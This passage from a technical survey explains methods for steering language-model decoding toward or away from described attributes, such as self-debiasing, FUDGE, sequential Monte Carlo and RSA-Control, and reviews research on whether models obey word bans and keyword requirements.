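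This result is hard to judge. A random word often makes the fragment ungrammatical, and a model could give it a lower score for that reason without predicting how the sentence will continue. On the other hand, many of the "wrong" fragments could still be continued into a sentence with every keyword, so even a perfect forecaster would lose some points. The fragments in the toxicity test contain even less, only the prompt and the first word of each continuation.

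The difficulty also depends on the constraint. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) call a constraint "prefix-checkable" if a system can guarantee meeting it by never choosing a word that immediately violates it. A ban on the word "bad" is prefix-checkable, but formality and topic are not. Neither is politeness, because a sentence that starts with "With all due respect," can become either a courteous objection or an insult.

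### Asking the model yes or no

The yes/no version avoids the problem of copied words, since the description appears in the question and the model only has to answer. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, had already tested it on finished text, calling it self-diagnosis. Their prompt contains the text in quotation marks, followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and stops where the answer should begin. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The models they tested had no instruction tuning.

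The test covered six attributes that Perspective API scores, including threats, profanity and toxicity. Schick and colleagues took most of their descriptions from Perspective's definitions, such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language" for toxicity. For each attribute, they collected 20,000 sentences generated by GPT-2, the 10,000 that Perspective rated most likely to have the attribute and the 10,000 it rated least likely. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the largest T5 model, with 11 billion, averaged 87.3%.

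These figures are much higher than the 50–60% for ranking toxic continuations, but the task was easier. The sentences came from the two extremes of Perspective's scale, and the researchers used 2,000 further examples to set each model's cut-off between "yes" and "no". Agreement with Perspective also doesn't make an answer correct. On toxicity, GPT2-XL's answers correlated with Perspective's scores (0.64) about as strongly as Perspective's scores had correlated with human annotators' judgements in an earlier study's small sample (0.65).

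Schick and colleagues also varied the prompt. Swapping "Yes" and "No" for "true" and "false" made little difference, and nor did most substitutions of single words. Removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" severely hurt almost every model. They then tried four descriptions of toxicity:

| Description | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language" (the default) | The baseline for the other three |
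| Perspective's full definition, which adds that the comment is likely to make people leave a discussion | Very similar to the default |
| "offensive, abusive or hateful language" | Better for the smaller models, worse for both T5 models |
| "toxic language", with no definition | Chance level for the smaller models, reasonable for the larger ones |

GPT2-XL did about equally well with all four wordings. The smaller models had apparently not learned what "toxic" means in this context, so the word alone did not help them. The T5 models' better results with the default wording are less informative, because Perspective supplied both that wording and the answers that counted as correct.

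The models in both sets of tests are small and old by present standards. Accuracy rose steeply with model size even in 2021, so a current model would probably score finished text far more accurately. Scores for unfinished text would still have the same uncertainty, because the words that determine whether the text fits the description may not have been written yet.

### Predicting the ending

Two older methods estimate how the text will end instead of judging the fragment as it stands. Yang and Klein's FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, does so with a trained classifier. They take finished texts labelled as having or lacking some attribute *a*, cut each text off at every possible point, and give each fragment the label of the *finished* text. A classifier trained on these fragments learns how often texts that start in a given way end up with the attribute. At each step,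 decoding combines its prediction with the model's own probabilities:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, a) \propto p(a \mid y_{\le t})\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

This is Bayes' rule for one token. The system rescales the products to sum to one before drawing the next token, which accounts for the denominator that Tu and colleagues dropped. In practice, it considers only the 200 most likely tokens. Multiplying the classifier's output by a constant would strengthen the constraint, as λ does, but Yang and Klein don't do this because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

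Yang and Klein's most demanding test was to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line of a couplet, the model had to write a second in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. They trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million samples of GPT-2's writing, and added up the predictors' log-probabilities. A rule-based checker passed 44% of the lines, compared with none from GPT-2 alone and 21% from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task. The checker was imperfect, since it passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. One successful line had to rhyme with "fear" and ended "That's pretty clear." The model could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable, as the metre required.

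The drawback is that someone has to train a predictor for each new constraint. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) points out that predicting whether an unfinished text will have an attribute is a very different task from classifying a finished one. Most off-the-shelf toxicity and sentiment classifiers are therefore unsuitable, which makes the approach much less convenient.

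Some methods get the training data with less effort. Meng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, need only a checker that returns yes or no for a finished text. They draw samples from the language model, run the checker on them, and use the results to train an auxiliary model that guides the generation of each token. If hardly any samples comply, the auxiliary model has almost nothing to learn from, so they use a partly trained version of it to steer the sampling towards compliant text and then correct for the resulting bias.

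Ashok and Póczos use the description to create training data for the classifier. The model first generates responses to the prompts it will have to handle. A capable language model then labels each response according to a description such as "Is written in the style of a British rapper", and the classifier is trained on the labelled responses. This works only as well as the labelling does, but the labelling model only has to label complete texts, not fragments.

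### Looking ahead

The other way to find out how a text will end is to write some more of it. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, took this approach, and the "summer" and "winter" example is originally theirs. Their method borrows from A* search, a classic algorithm for finding paths, which ranks each partial route by its score so far plus an estimate of what remains. For each candidate token, the system generates a short continuation and looks for the keywords that are still missing. The estimate is

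$$h = \lambda_2 \max_{a}\, \log\, \max_{t'}\; p(a \text{ at position } t')$$

where *a* ranges over the missing keywords and *t'* over the positions in the continuation. The system takes the most favourable keyword at its most favourable position, so "winter" gains if "snow" becomes probable at any point in the next few words. The continuation does not have to contain "snow" itself.

Lu and colleagues compared this with their earlier NeuroLogic decoding, which rewards a keyword only once the text has begun to include it. When they tested GPT-2 on CommonGen without fine-tuning, the share of concepts covered barely changed, from 96.7% to 97.1%, but the sentences were much better. Their score on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference sentences written by people, rose from 24.7 to 28.6, and human raters preferred them too. In one example from a fine-tuned model, the keywords were "cut",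 "piece", "use" and "wood". The older method produced "Piece of wood used for cutting." With lookahead, the model produced "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw." Without lookahead, the search adds keywords as soon as it can and then has to build a sentence around them.

For keywords, the estimate comes directly from the model's own probabilities. Tone can't be estimated this way, so a classifier has to score the continuation, and Ashok and Póczos adapted the method accordingly for their tests. An ordinary classifier works if the continuation runs to the end of the text, which is an advantage over FUDGE. However, the simplest version generates only the most obvious continuation, and a fragment whose most obvious ending is polite may also have many impolite endings.

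Writing a continuation for every candidate at every step is also slow. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) say in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* that full lookahead takes too much computation to be practical, and they offer a faster version. The faster version improved on greedy decoding by about 4–21% in satisfying hard constraints on CommonGen and by about 4–10% in a test of harmless text generation.

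### Keeping many drafts and correcting their weights

Most of the recent work uses sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that develops many drafts in parallel. Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) describe it simply in *Self-Steering Language Models*. The system starts with several empty drafts, each with a weight of 1. It extends every draft by a token or a word and multiplies the draft's weight by a score for the new part. From time to time it resamples, dropping drafts with low weights and replacing them with copies of drafts with high weights. At the end it picks a draft at random, with probability proportional to weight.

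The weights correct the distortion caused by merely deleting forbidden tokens. In the earlier example of a ban on "bad", the word appeared in nine out of ten A texts and no B texts, so about 9% of the output should have opened with A, but half still did. Suppose the system has 100 drafts, 50 that open with A and 50 that open with B. When it deletes "bad" from an A draft, it removes 90% of the probability at that point, so it multiplies the draft's weight by 0.1. The A drafts then have a total weight of 5 and the B drafts 50, which gives A the correct share of 5 out of 55, or about 9%.

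Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine this correction with constraints that are too slow to check for every possible token. Their weight for a draft after *t* tokens is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} \cdot L(y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{\Phi(y_{\le t})}{\Phi(y_{<t})}$$

For yes-or-no rules, *L* is the share of the next-token probability that passes the quick checks, which was 0.1 in the example. Φ is the score from the slow check, which the system computes only for the token it chose. The fraction's denominator cancels the previous step's numerator, as in Bayes' rule. The constraint therefore counts once however long the text is, as Tu and colleagues' derivation required.

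Loula and colleagues also prove that choosing tokens one at a time gives exactly the right distribution if the score for each prefix equals the *expected* score of the finished text. FUDGE trains its classifier to estimate this quantity. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, but a rough estimate is enough when the drafts are weighted, because the finished texts get their weight from the score for complete text. A poor prefix score still wastes computation on the wrong drafts and, with only a few drafts, may lose all the good ones, but the error disappears as the number of drafts grows. Beam search has no such guarantee, because it cannot recover a text that it has wrongly dropped.

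A prefix may get a score of zero only if every possible completion would also get zero. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which requires generated text to meet yes-or-no constraints, makes this explicit by defining separate scores for prefixes and complete texts. A keyword constraint would allow "The team is" because it can still become a sentence about running drills on a field. A checker meant for complete text would give the fragment zero and end the draft.

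Loula and colleagues tested their system on writing Python for data analysis, writing database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. With it, small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size. It also did better than methods that check constraints only at the end, while using a fifth to a tenth as many drafts. Removing the weight correction, the slow checks or the resampling made performance worse. Loula and colleagues list a critique by another language model among the scores that could guide generation, but all four tasks have formal rules, so the results are weak evidence of how well a critique for politeness would work.

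In DisCIPL, a system by Grand and colleagues, a capable "planner" model turns a request in ordinary language into a short program, which then controls many copies of a small "follower" model. The program can set a draft's weight to zero for breaking a rule, lower it for a partial failure, or use a language model as a judge. In one example, the fourth word of a sentence has to be "Glasgow". One draft starts with "The year begins", so the program forces "Glasgow" in next. The follower gives that word a very low probability, so the draft's weight falls sharply and the system drops it in favour of drafts where the word fits.

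This removes the doubt about word overlap for anything a program can count, because the description is no longer used as the score. It also means that the same prompt doesn't have to be used for both proposing words and weighting them. The planner can write one prompt that includes the constraint, for proposing words, and another that contains only the instruction to write "a sentence that is grammatically correct and makes sense", for weighting them. The weights then cancel the bias from the first prompt. Without such a correction, small models that have to use "dog", "throw" and "frisbee" tend to produce sentences in which two dogs throw frisbees at each other.

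With GPT-4o as planner and a follower of only 1 billion parameters, DisCIPL did better than GPT-4o itself on tightly constrained sentences and came close to o1, a leading reasoning model at the time. Its weak point is the planner's translation of the request into a program. If the program crashes, the planner receives the error and tries again. But if the planner translates the request incorrectly and the program still runs, there is no error to prompt a retry, and the system reliably enforces the wrong rule.

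Two papers reduce the need for extra training. Some earlier systems, including ones for controlling toxicity, trained additional neural networks to estimate how promising each draft was. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) replaces these networks with a reward and a lookahead term, neither of which needs training. *LatticeBridge* (2026) replaces attribute classifiers with anchors supplied with each task and an automaton, a simple formal device that tracks which patterns a sequence can still complete. This method suits required words and structures better than rudeness, because there is no comparable device for tracking rudeness.

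*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) calls constraints like toxicity "doubly hard" because the probabilities are difficult to compute for any constraint, and these constraints exist only as a neural network that scores whole texts. Sequential Monte Carlo addresses the first problem but still relies on the network's scores. If the network fails to detect veiled insults, adding more drafts will only reproduce that error more closely.

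## Describing what must not appear

Turning a positive description into a negative one takes more than adding "not". A writer asked to mention snow has something to include, but a request not to mention it brings up snow and rules out one word without suggesting what to write instead.

The word "not" also has little effect on the satisfaction score that Tu and colleagues used, because the score averages over the description's tokens and "This will not be a rude comment" differs from "This will be a rude comment" by only one word. After an insult, "rude" is likely in either sentence.

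### What "not racist" suggests

When Schick and colleagues designed self-debiasing, they considered simply asking the model for text without the unwanted attribute. One of their two main arguments against this was that models of the time handled negation badly. Kassner and Schütze had found in 2020 that BERT-type models, which fill in missing words, struggled to distinguish negated sentences from ordinary ones.

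The other argument is that a negated description still suggests what the text is about. If a document opens with "The following text is not racist:", a reader expects something that someone might take for racist, or at least something about race. "The sun is shining" would be a strange continuation, because nobody needs to be told that it isn't racist. The opening doesn't say that the text has anything to do with race, but people infer it from the fact that someone bothered to write the opening. Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature. A model trained to continue documents learns the same pattern. Better handling of negation would not remove this problem, because text related to racism really is more likely after such an opening, and even a perfect predictor of documents would reflect that.

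Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, found that a description meant to prevent toxic language can increase it, even when it contains no negative words. They gave GPT2-large 1,199 openings known to lead to toxic text, first alone and then after the line "The following sentences contain polite, respectful, peaceful and clean language:". With that line, the share of continuations that Perspective API scored as toxic rose from 51.9% to 58.4%. The average over six kinds of unwanted language, including threats and profanity, rose from 22.2% to 25.1%.

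Like Schick and colleagues, Wang and Demberg suggest that this happens because people rarely say a text is clean unless someone might think otherwise. Trouble with the word "not" cannot explain the result. Wang and Demberg tested only one polite description, and only on openings that were already offensive, so others may work better. Still, GPT-2 had not been trained to follow instructions, so it was unlikely to treat the description as a command.

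### Describing the unwanted text and moving away from it

Self-debiasing describes the unwanted text in a line such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language:" and then suppresses the words that this line makes more probable. The description contains no negation, and its tendency to bring out rude text helps identify which words to suppress.

For each possible next word *w*, let *d* be the rise in its probability when the description *C* comes before the prefix *x*:

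$$d = p(w \mid C, x) - p(w \mid x)$$

The new probability is then

$$\tilde{p}(w \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(w \mid x) & \text{if } d \le 0 \\ e^{-\lambda d}\, p(w \mid x) & \text{if } d > 0 \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, "idiot" had a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.10 after a description of a rude comment. The increase is 0.08, so at λ = 10 the system multiplies the word's probability by e^(−0.8), or 0.45. At λ = 50 the factor is e^(−4), or 0.018, which reduces the probability from 0.02 to under 0.0004. The system then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

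Schick and colleagues considered setting the probability of every such word to zero. They decided against it because perplexity, one of their measures of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one word that occurs in the text. For the same reason, they never let the factor fall below 0.01.

They considered the method's most important advantage to be that it preserves the relative probabilities of most words. If the description makes neither "table" nor "chair" more likely, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. By contrast, a direct request for text that isn't rude can change the probability of every word. The method also extends easily to several descriptions at once by using the largest rise in probability that any of them produces, but each description needs its own run of the model at every step, so the extra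 computation grows with the number of descriptions.

At λ = 50, self-debiasing reduced six kinds of unwanted language in GPT2-XL's output by about half on average. But Schick and colleagues found that it often suppressed harmless words too. It also evaluates each word using only the text before it. After "My boss called me an", the word "idiot" may look like an insult, even though the sentence is a complaint about one.

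### Differences and ratios

The size of the rise is not the only way to measure how strongly a description favours a word. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, write formulas that add and subtract whole models. In "*M* − 0.6 *M*_toxic", *M* is the ordinary model and *M*_toxic is the same model with a prompt that encourages toxic text. The arithmetic applies to log-probabilities, and the system divides the result by the sum of the weights, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If *p* is a word's ordinary probability, *q* is its probability under the toxic prompt and λ is the weight, this works out to

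$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto p(w) \left( \frac{p(w)}{q(w)} \right)^{\lambda/(1-\lambda)}$$

At a weight of 0.6, the exponent is 1.5. This method uses the *ratio* of the two probabilities, whereas self-debiasing uses their difference. The table shows how much this matters, using invented probabilities. The last three columns give the factor by which each method multiplies the word's probability before rescaling.

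| Word | Normal probability | Probability after the description | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | Subtraction, weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| imbecile | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| you | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.018 | 0.76 |
| friend | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

Self-debiasing barely suppresses "imbecile", although the description makes it ten times more likely, because the word's probability is tiny with or without the description. It also treats "you" exactly like "idiot", which may partly explain why it suppresses so many harmless words. Subtraction handles both cases better, but it nearly triples the probability of "friend", even though the request was only to avoid rudeness.

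Dekoninck and colleagues fix this with an operator called a union, which takes the larger of a word's two log-probabilities. Subtracting the union of *M*_toxic and *M* penalises a word only if the toxic prompt makes it more likely, so "friend" keeps its normal probability. They used the union at weights as high as 0.96, where the exponent is 24. At that weight even "you" would keep only about 1% of its probability, yet the output's perplexity was no worse than without guidance.

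They tested the formulas on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the website 4chan. With Llama-2-13b, the average toxicity score was 0.288 without guidance, 0.251 with self-debiasing, 0.208 with plain subtraction and 0.201 with the union at 0.96. The comparison is rather unfair to self-debiasing, because they ran it only at λ = 10 and Schick and colleagues had found much stronger effects at 50 and 100. The union's advantage over plain subtraction is small. When GPT-4 compared their replies for toxicity and relevance, it chose the union's in 40% of cases and plain subtraction's in 38%.

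### Comparing the unwanted description with a wanted one

RSA-Control uses descriptions of both kinds of text. Its name comes from Rational Speech Acts, a theory in which speakers choose words by considering how a listener will interpret them. The listener in RSA-Control is a calculation. It estimates which of several descriptions the text so far fits best, by comparing how probable each new word is after each description:

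$$L(a \mid w_{\le n}) = \frac{p(w_n \mid w_{<n}, a)\; L(a \mid w_{<n})}{\sum_{a'} p(w_n \mid w_{<n}, a')\; L(a' \mid w_{<n})}$$

Here *a* is the wanted description, *a'* ranges over all the descriptions including the unwanted ones, and *w*ₙ is the new word. This is Bayes' rule, with every description equally likely at the start. Decoding then favours words that make the wanted description more credible:

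$$\tilde{p}(w_n) \propto p(w_n \mid w_{<n})\; L(a \mid w_{\le n})^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α acts as the guidance weight. Suppose there are two descriptions, one polite and one rude, and "idiot" has a probability of 0.02 after the polite one and 0.10 after the rude one. If "idiot" is the first word, the listener's estimated probability that the text is polite falls from one half to one sixth. At α = 1, "idiot" loses two-thirds of its probability relative to a word that is equally likely after both descriptions. Wang and Demberg used values from 10 to 25, which practically rule out the word.

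They don't keep α fixed. At each step, the system first tries a basic value α₀ on the five most probable words and measures two ratios. One, *r*_c, shows how much of their ordinary probability the chosen words keep, and the other, *r*_a, shows how much more confident the listener becomes. The final value is

$$\alpha = \alpha_0 + \frac{r_c}{r_a}\,\alpha_1$$

so the system adds most of the extra strength α₁ when the basic value has achieved little and done little damage to fluency.

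For toxicity, Wang and Demberg contrasted six descriptions of unwanted text with one description of wanted text, the same "polite, respectful" line that made GPT-2 worse when used alone. With α between 10 and 20, RSA-Control reduced the average rate of unwanted language from 22.2% to 10.3%. Self-debiasing reached 11.1% with slightly worse perplexity. Human annotators saw a larger difference in a sample of 50 prompts, judging 67% of the unguided continuations toxic, 39% of those from self-debiasing and 28% of those from RSA-Control. They also rated RSA-Control's continuations less coherent than the unguided ones, at 4.40 out of 5 against 4.73. Wang and Demberg argue that some loss of coherence is unavoidable because a non-toxic continuation of a toxic sentence has to change the subject.

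The polite line probably works here because the listener compares it with its opposites. Any line about how clean or rude a text is suggests a touchy subject, but the comparison cancels out what the descriptions share and leaves only the difference between polite and rude. This means that even a negated description can be useful. In a test of social stereotypes, the wanted description was "The following text does not discriminate against people because of their", followed by a category such as race, and the unwanted one was the same line without the negation.

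That test uses pairs of sentences, and an unbiased model should prefer the more stereotyped sentence in 50% of them. For race, GPT2-large's preference fell from 62.2% to 45.9%. But for nationality it fell from 47.8% to 37.7%, which is further from 50%. Moving away from an unwanted description can overshoot because the formula doesn't identify the point where the bias is gone.

### Excluding a whole category

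A model can often recognise a rude word from the word itself, but the name "William Lamb" does not show that he was a politician. *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces COGNAC, a test built around constraints that require knowledge about the things named. In one example, the prompt asks for citizens of the UK, gives three sentences about such people, two of them about prime ministers, and ends with "avoid mentioning any politician". GPT-3 continued with William Lamb, Viscount Melbourne, who "served as Home Secretary and Prime Minister".

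Part of the test comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. In this part, the excluded category always lies within the topic, as when the prompt asks for motor vehicles but no cars. The rest comes from Wikidata, a database of facts about people, places and other things. For this part, Chen and colleagues excluded whatever GPT-2 XL was most likely to write about. An output conforms if a program finds at least one name that the database lists under the topic and none that it lists under the excluded category. The program would miss a politician whose name is not listed.

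Their method, COGNACGEN, makes the model write out what it knows before it starts on the text. To exclude wine, the system asks "What are some examples of wine?" and collects answers such as "merlot", "cabernet", "pinot noir" and "pinot gris". It does the same for the topic. During decoding, it raises the scores of tokens that continue a name from the topic's list and lowers those of tokens that continue a name from the excluded list:

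$$o_j + \alpha\, o_j^{t} - \beta\, o_j^{c}$$

Here *o*ⱼ is the model's own score for each token at step *j*, before the system converts scores into probabilities. The terms *o*ⱼᵗ and *o*ⱼᶜ are 1 for tokens that the topic's list and the excluded list, respectively, pick out at that step, and 0 for the rest. The weights α and β set how strongly each term affects the score.

Names that span several tokens need more care, because penalising "noir" everywhere to block "pinot noir" would also discourage "film noir". COGNACGEN therefore stores each list of names in a trie, a tree in which every path from the root spells out one name. In the wine trie, the root leads to "merlot", "cabernet" and "pinot", and "pinot" leads to "noir" and "gris", so the system penalises "noir" only directly after "pinot".

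Users phrase requests in many ways, so COGNACGEN also has to work out the topic and the excluded category from the whole instruction. Chen and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters to do this, using the model's own lists as targets. They tested COGNACGEN on phrasings absent from the training data. The table gives the WordNet results in per cent.

| Model | Parameters | On topic | Mentions the excluded category | Conforms |
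|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 86.8 | 74.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 57.0 | 34.8 | 22.4 |
| COGNACGEN | 1.5 billion | 54.8 | 22.4 | 32.4 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 82.6 | 33.6 | 49.0 |

COGNACGEN's guidance nearly tripled the conformance of GPT-2 XL, the model it runs on, and took it past the far larger GPT-3. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did best in this 2022 test, without any guidance. Its lead came from staying on topic, which instruction tuning had made it much better at. But among on-topic outputs, InstructGPT and COGNACGEN each mentioned the excluded category about 41% of the time.

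A further experiment on Wikidata tested the decoding method separately from the model's knowledge. When Chen and colleagues supplied the topic and the excluded category directly, COGNACGEN conformed in 35.8% of cases, compared with 19.8% for self-debiasing. After they replaced the model's lists with the database's own, COGNACGEN's conformance rose to 73.0%, and the share of outputs that mentioned the excluded category fell from 14.2% to 0.4%. Nearly all the remaining failures were outputs with no name from the topic. No real list of politicians is complete, however, and the checker used the same database, so this result shows what perfect knowledge of the test's lists would achieve.

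Removing the trie reduced conformance from 35.8% to 10.4%. Mentions of the excluded category also fell, to 3.2%, but only 11.2% of outputs stayed on topic. Without the trie, the system boosted fragments of names in no particular order and rarely produced any complete name.

### Do current models obey "do not mention"?

Dekoninck and colleagues warned in 2023 that telling a model "do not mention cats" might make it more likely to mention them. At the time, there was reason to doubt that larger models would solve the problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which larger models were no better at negation than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. Only instruction tuning helped. The same paper cites a recent audit in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question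 contained a simple negation. The audit tested judgement, though, rather than the ability to write without a forbidden word.

In text generation, banning words now works much more often than it fails. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Say It!* with 194 Italian cards from Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using the forbidden words on its card. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when it wasn't told what they were. The rate rose to 91.2% when the prompt listed the words and banned them along with related forms. It would have fallen if naming the words had mainly made the model more likely to use them.

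The larger gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% compliance when it could reason before answering and 72.2% when it could not. With reasoning, its few failures were words that shared a root with a forbidden word, never the forbidden word itself. Candussio and colleagues also tried steering Gemma's internal activations away from the forbidden concepts without naming them in the prompt. This gave about 56% compliance, well below the plain instruction.

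Bans are weakest when the forbidden word is the obvious answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions with one clear answer, asked for exactly one word, and banned that answer, for example asking for the capital of France without "Paris". The model used the banned word in 5% of attempts when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. The test is harsh because a one-word reply can hardly answer the question without the banned word, whereas a Taboo player can always describe the word another way.

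Rana also checked whether the ban itself made the forbidden word more likely. It did in 27% of the prompts where the model broke the rule and in 13% of those where it complied, or about one prompt in six overall. So naming a word can increase its probability, as Dekoninck and colleagues feared, but most failures happened because the ban lowered the probability too little. When the word was the obvious answer, the ban cut its probability by 0.90 on average if the model complied and by only 0.19 if it didn't.

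*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looks for a machine version of the "white bear" effect, in which people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. The researchers gave nine open models a ban on a word, added filler text of varying length, and then measured the word's probability. In most of the models, the word was more likely soon after the ban than after a lot of filler, although gpt-oss-20b showed little or no such effect. But the main comparison is between a recent ban and a distant one, when it should be between a ban and no ban. Any recent mention of a word tends to make it more likely, so the result doesn't show that forbidding a word raises its probability more than mentioning it does.

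*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a concept the model was told to suppress was easier to detect in its internal activations than one that never came up, but harder to detect than one the prompt simply mentioned. This means the instruction weakens the concept without erasing it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters have components that handle negation correctly. The models give wrong answers because attention in the late layers favours simple shortcuts, and disabling the parts responsible greatly improved accuracy.

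Larger models are not consistently worse at following bans than requirements. *FireBench* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) took 200 writing and programming tasks and added either content that the answer had to include or content that it had to leave out. Of 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five did worse on the bans, five did better and GPT-4.1 did equally well on both. The average scores were 84.5% for requirements and 85.9% for bans. GPT-5 wrote both sets of rules and may have made one set easier, but a general inability to follow bans would still have shown up in the scores.

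The number of constraints matters more than whether they are negative. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to twelve constraints at a time, including forbidden words and letters. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, met all seven constraints less than half the time when given seven. Failures were nearly independent, so each added constraint is another chance to fail. With each addition, constraints on structure lost twice as much of their original success rate as constraints on words.

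Developers still advise users to describe what they want where they can. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, recommends asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of writing "Do not use markdown". The positive version gives the model something to write. The guide's sample prompts still contain plain bans such as "Do not use LaTeX". It suggests adding the reason for a ban, for instance that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. The model can then also leave out other symbols the engine cannot pronounce, which a ban on ellipses alone would allow.

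## Required keywords

A keyword constraint can require the exact word, allow its inflections, or allow any word for the same concept. If the keywords are "run", "team", "field" and "drill", the sentence "The squad ran a drill on the field." satisfies two of them under the first version, three under the second and all four under the third.

| What the text must contain | Checker | Keywords found |
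|---|---|---|
| The exact word | A search for the string of letters | field, drill |
| Any inflection of the word | A program that reduces words to dictionary form | run, field, drill |
| The concept | A list of synonyms, a language model or a person | run, team, field, drill |

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) describe IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes every word on a list. The words must match exactly, so "strategic" is an error if the list has "strategy", though such near misses are counted separately from missing words. Their program recognises a near miss by looking for the first 80% of the required word's letters. They give "accountable" for "accountability" as an example of a near miss, but by that rule it would count as a missing word, because the two share only the first nine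 of fourteen letters.

A requirement can also restrict how a keyword is used. *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of conflicting instructions, includes constraints on a keyword's order, paragraph, part of speech and dictionary definition. A search for "run" will match "The coach runs the team", even if the user meant running on foot. A description can state the intended meaning in a few words, but then a language model or a person has to check that the text follows it.

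### CommonGen and keyword coverage

Most of the experiments on keywords use CommonGen, a dataset that Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) built from captions of photos and videos. They picked groups of three to five everyday nouns and verbs that occur together in captions, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". A model must write a sentence that describes an ordinary scene and uses every word in the group, in any inflection. The test set has 1,497 groups of four or five words. No two words from the same test group appear together in a training group, so a model cannot just reuse a scene it has seen.

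Keyword coverage is the percentage of required words that appear in an output, averaged over all outputs. A program first reduces the words in each output to their dictionary forms. Sentences written by people scored 99.33%.

Coverage does not measure whether a sentence makes sense. In Lin and colleagues' results, ConstLeven, a model designed to work required words into its output, covered 94.5% of the keywords, and a fine-tuned GPT-2 covered 79.1%. Five graduate students compared the sentences of six models on 100 groups of keywords for which every model had used all the words. They ranked ConstLeven's sentence first in 3.2% of cases and GPT-2's in 21.5%.

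### Guiding the search with a description

Tu and colleagues tested their satisfaction score on CommonGen with the description "This will be a sentence with these concepts:", followed by the keywords. Every decoding method got the same instruction in the prompt, so the table, which gives keyword coverage in per cent, shows the effect of guidance beyond that of prompting alone.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Guided by the description |
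|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 87.5 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 93.6 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 88.7 | 89.4 | 97.6 |

The largest model gained the most and passed Text-Davinci-003's 96.1%. Text-Davinci-003 is an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The guided sentences were also closer to human-written ones, so the extra keywords did not make the output worse on average. Guidance took 4.8 seconds per sentence, compared with 1.0 for greedy decoding. Tu and colleagues ran their own version of NeuroLogic A\*esque, the lookahead method, which reached similar coverage but took much longer.

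If the model misses each keyword independently, including 97.6% of keywords means that about one sentence in ten will lack at least one of its four or five required words. At 88.7%, about four sentences in ten will.

The description produced these gains with help from the search, which also considered the keywords' own tokens at every step. Adding those tokens would have changed nothing without the score, since a token outside the 2*k* most probable extensions cannot be among the *k* best on probability alone. But without the added tokens, the search could never have picked "snow" where the model ranked it low. Tu and colleagues do not report a run with the score and no added tokens, so we can't tell how much the description would achieve without them. The method also needs the keywords as a separate list, which a constraint such as "be polite" could not supply.

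The sample outputs from LLaMA-2-13B-Chat give another reason for caution about the baselines. Ordinary decoding keeps misspelling the keywords, as in "lipstik", "pumkin" and "sung glasses", which is strange for a model of that size. A setting that stops the model from repeating sequences of tokens from its prompt could cause this, though Tu and colleagues do not mention one. If such a setting was the cause, some of the gain for this model came from avoiding a handicap that ordinary decoding should not have had.

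### Sentences that use every word and make no sense

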